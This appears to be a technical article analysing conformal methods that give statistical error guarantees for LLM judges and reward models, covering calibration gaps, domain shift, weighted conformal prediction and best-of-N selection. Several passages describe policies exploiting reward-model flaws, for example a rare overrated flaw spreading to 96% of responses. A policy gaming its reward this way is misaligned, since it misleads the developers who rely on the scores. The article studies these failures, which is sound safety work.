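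The team tested four judges on the first three benchmarks below and two of those judges on the others. Each dataset had about 2,000 pairs, half of them used for calibration, and the results are averages over 1,000 random splits.

| Benchmark | Errors if the judge never abstains | Verdicts accepted | Errors among accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 11–19% | 59–98% | 9.8–9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 19–23% | 43–58% | 9.7–9.9% |
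| MT-Bench | 22–26% | 25–54% | 9.7–9.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 29–32% | 14–20% | 9.4–9.5% |
| JudgeBench | 40–42% | 2–11% | 5.2–5.9% |

The average error rate stayed below the target every time, but the judges almost always abstained on difficult pairs. A stricter target also leads to more abstention. With a 5% target on MT-Bench, SCOPE accepted only 2% of the smallest judge's verdicts and 7% of the largest's. The data excluded ties, so the share accepted could be lower in ordinary use, where many responses are about equally good.

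The published proof of SCOPE's guarantee has a gap. It treats the new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs even after the threshold is set, but the threshold is set using only the calibration pairs. Suppose the target error rate is 10% and 30% of a judge's verdicts are wrong at every level of entropy. No threshold can meet the target, so SCOPE should always abstain. But the judge has a 2.8% chance of being right on all ten calibration pairs with the lowest entropy. If that happens, SCOPE accepts some verdicts on new pairs, and 30% of those will be wrong.

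Ordinary conformal methods avoid this problem because widening an interval can never make it miss more often. SCOPE's error rate, however, can go up or down as it accepts more verdicts. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) shows on synthetic data that standard conformal risk control can exceed its target in such cases. With 1,000 calibration pairs and an informative entropy score, lucky runs matter much less, which would explain SCOPE's good results.

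*Trust or Escalate* (Jung et al., 2024) is an older, more conservative method. It runs the judge several times with different examples of human choices in the prompt and uses the agreement between runs as the confidence score. It starts with a very high confidence threshold and lowers it step by step, stopping before a statistical upper bound on the error rate exceeds the target. Verdicts below the threshold can go to a stronger judge. With a target of 10% and a bound that holds with 90% confidence, a group of 200 accepted pairs can contain at most 14 errors, compared with 19 for SCOPE. A group without errors needs at least 22 pairs to qualify, compared with ten for SCOPE. The method guarantees that the error rate will be below the target for 90% of calibration samples, but it abstains more often.

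That method compares two responses at a time. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, extend it to choosing the best of many, which is harder to calibrate because higher confidence no longer reliably means fewer errors. They compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the higher threshold gave less agreement with people. When a 72-billion-parameter judge chose between summaries, this happened in 14% of threshold pairs with five candidates and 34% with twenty.

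Their method first builds a shortlist. If the judge puts the human favourite in its top three on 90 of 99 calibration prompts, a shortlist of three contains the favourite at least 90% of the time. The judge then picks a response from the shortlist only if that response's lead over the others exceeds a calibrated threshold. Within the shortlist, higher confidence almost always meant more agreement. With a 10% error limit at each stage, the method guarantees that at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of its picks match the human favourite, again for most calibration samples.

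This guarantee depends on the extra assumption that the shortlist doesn't miss the favourite more often when the judge is confident. Li and colleagues found support for this assumption in their data, but exchangeability doesn't ensure it. Suppose the shortlist misses the favourite on 10% of all prompts, the judge makes a pick on 20% of prompts, and half of the misses fall among those. The shortlist then misses the favourite on 25% of the prompts where the judge makes a pick, and the guarantee drops from 81% to about 68%.

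All of these thresholds could use the size of a reward model's margin instead of a judge's confidence. The developer would only need labelled pairs and margins that are larger for correct predictions than for wrong ones. A reward model would also not need a second run with the order of the responses swapped.

### A reward model with conformal intervals

A Bradley-Terry score has no true value for an interval to contain, so *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* trains a reward model on numerical ratings, such as the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer. The model's head predicts several quantiles for each response, and the middle one is used as the reward.

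Suppose the quantiles divide the possible ratings into 20 bands, each meant to have a 5% chance of containing the actual rating. For each held-out response, the method tries the narrowest band, then the narrowest run of two neighbouring bands, and so on, until the run contains the actual rating. If 18 bands are enough for 90% of these responses, the interval for each new response is its narrowest run of 18 bands. Unlike the plus-or-minus rule, this lets the interval's width vary between responses.

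During policy training, the method treats a wide interval as a noisy reward and shrinks the response's advantage. It multiplies the advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

where the signal variance is the estimated real variation in reward between responses to the same prompt. If it is 4, a response with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its advantage, and one with a noise variance of 36 keeps 10%.

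The paper's formula appears to overestimate the noise. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.64 to get a standard deviation, but in a normal distribution that interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. This doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance. If the scores in a group have a variance of 4 and the real noise variance is 1, the formula estimates a noise variance of 4 and leaves no signal, so the policy learns almost nothing from that group.

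The experiments measure how well the model predicts ratings for the half of test responses with the narrowest intervals. The table shows R², the share of variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best competing method | Conformal reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
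| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The intervals help identify responses the model can score accurately, though the gain over the best alternative is small. The table doesn't show how often the intervals contained the true rating, which is what the conformal step guarantees. All the results are from fixed datasets, so they don't test the abstract's claim that the method reduces reward hacking.

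The method also doesn't adapt to a changing policy. It calibrates once, on a fifth of the original training data, and uses the same number of bands throughout policy training. The paper acknowledges that a severe change in the data could make its intervals unreliable.

### New domains and changing policies

In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly coverage can fall on unfamiliar questions. They use conformal prediction to decide how many answers a policy should write to each training question, and a program checks the answers without human ratings. They calibrated the method on school maths problems from GSM8K, with a coverage target of 88%, and then tried it on harder questions.

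| Questions | Estimated distance from GSM8K | Guaranteed coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Algebra problems | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Mixed competition maths | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

A user who asked for 88% coverage would get a miss rate of 30% instead of 12% on the science questions. Fayyazi and colleagues still call the method robust because coverage stayed above the guaranteed level.

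The guaranteed coverage is reduced by the total variation distance between the two sets of questions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The team estimated this distance from only a few features, including how often the policy solved the questions and how much their wording overlapped, so the full distance could be far larger. When Afrin and Shihab compared domains, a simple classifier could usually tell their questions apart perfectly, which implies a distance close to 1 and would reduce the guaranteed coverage to zero.

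A changing policy causes the same problem more gradually. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound on how far a reward model's errors can distort a policy's average reward. The bound starts from the model's error on its training data and multiplies it by a factor that grows as the policy's responses move away from that data.

Fayyazi and colleagues recalibrate every 50 training steps to account for the changing policy. Over 300 steps, this took 38,400 extra answers, all checked automatically. Recalibrating a reward model would require new human ratings each time.

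Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, is designed to reuse the old labels. It weights each calibration case by its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. It then chooses the interval so that the cases whose errors fit within it carry 90% of the total weight, rather than making up 90% of the cases.

Suppose a policy used to write lists in one response out of 11, and 9 of the 99 calibration responses are lists. The reward model's error is at most 0.5 on the 90 plain responses and about 2 on the lists. The ordinary rule sets the half-width to the 90th smallest error, 0.5, so its intervals are too narrow for all the lists. After training, half of the policy's responses are lists, so coverage falls to about 50%. The weighted rule gives each list a weight of 5.5 and each plain response 0.55. The lists then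 carry half the total weight, which raises the half-width to about 2 and restores coverage.

To compute the weights, the developer must know how likely each response was before and after the change. A policy's token probabilities provide this, but only if the developer can still calculate them for the model that wrote the calibration responses. Many public preference datasets include responses from models no longer available. In a new domain, the developer must also estimate how the prompts have changed. The method also assumes that people would give the same response to the same prompt the rating they gave it before.

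Long responses also make the weights extreme. If training makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely, and a few such responses can outweigh the rest of the calibration data.

Rare responses cause a similar problem. In the policy training example, a flaw that first appeared in one response out of 1,000 ended up in 96% of them. A calibration set of 99 responses from the original policy has a 91% chance of containing no flawed response. In that case, the whole set has a weight of about 4, while a new flawed response has a weight of 960. No finite interval can include 90% of the total weight, so the weighted rule returns an infinite interval, which is valid but useless.

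### Responses chosen for their scores

Best-of-N sampling breaks exchangeability even if the prompts and policy stay the same, because the winning response tends to be one that the reward model scored too high. In the earlier example of equally good responses with standard normal errors, an interval of the score plus or minus 1.64 covers the true value for 90% of ordinary responses, but coverage for the winner falls quickly as N grows.

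| Responses sampled | Coverage for the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 16 | 44% |
| 64 | 4% |

If response quality varies as much as the errors do, coverage for the best of 16 is about 69%.

A developer can restore the guarantee by running best-of-16 on a set of prompts, asking people to rate the winners, and using the reward model's errors on those winners to set the interval. Future winners are then exchangeable with the rated ones, as long as the prompt distribution, the policy, the reward model and the number of samples per prompt all stay the same. The intervals will be wider than for ordinary responses, and people have to rate new winners whenever one of those conditions changes.

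Choosing between whole policies creates another selection effect. Prinster and colleagues point out that weighted intervals can be valid for any policy fixed in advance, but lose their guarantee if the developer uses them to pick the policy. The policy that looks best will often be one whose risk was underestimated by chance.

Their own method limits the policy rather than widening the intervals. It starts from a trusted policy and caps how much more likely a new policy may make any response. It raises the cap from its lowest value, using labelled responses from the trusted policy to estimate the rate of unacceptable responses at each cap, and stops before the first cap whose estimate exceeds the user's limit. With a cap of 5, the flaw that began in one response out of 1,000 could appear in at most 0.5% of the new policy's responses, however much the reward model overrates it. The cap also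 limits every calibration weight to at most 5.

Prinster and colleagues tested the approach on tasks such as designing biological molecules, where an experiment or simulation can show whether a proposal is acceptable. To use it with a reward model, a developer would need people to label which of the trusted policy's responses are unacceptable, because the developer can't detect the errors the cap is meant to limit from the reward model's own scores.
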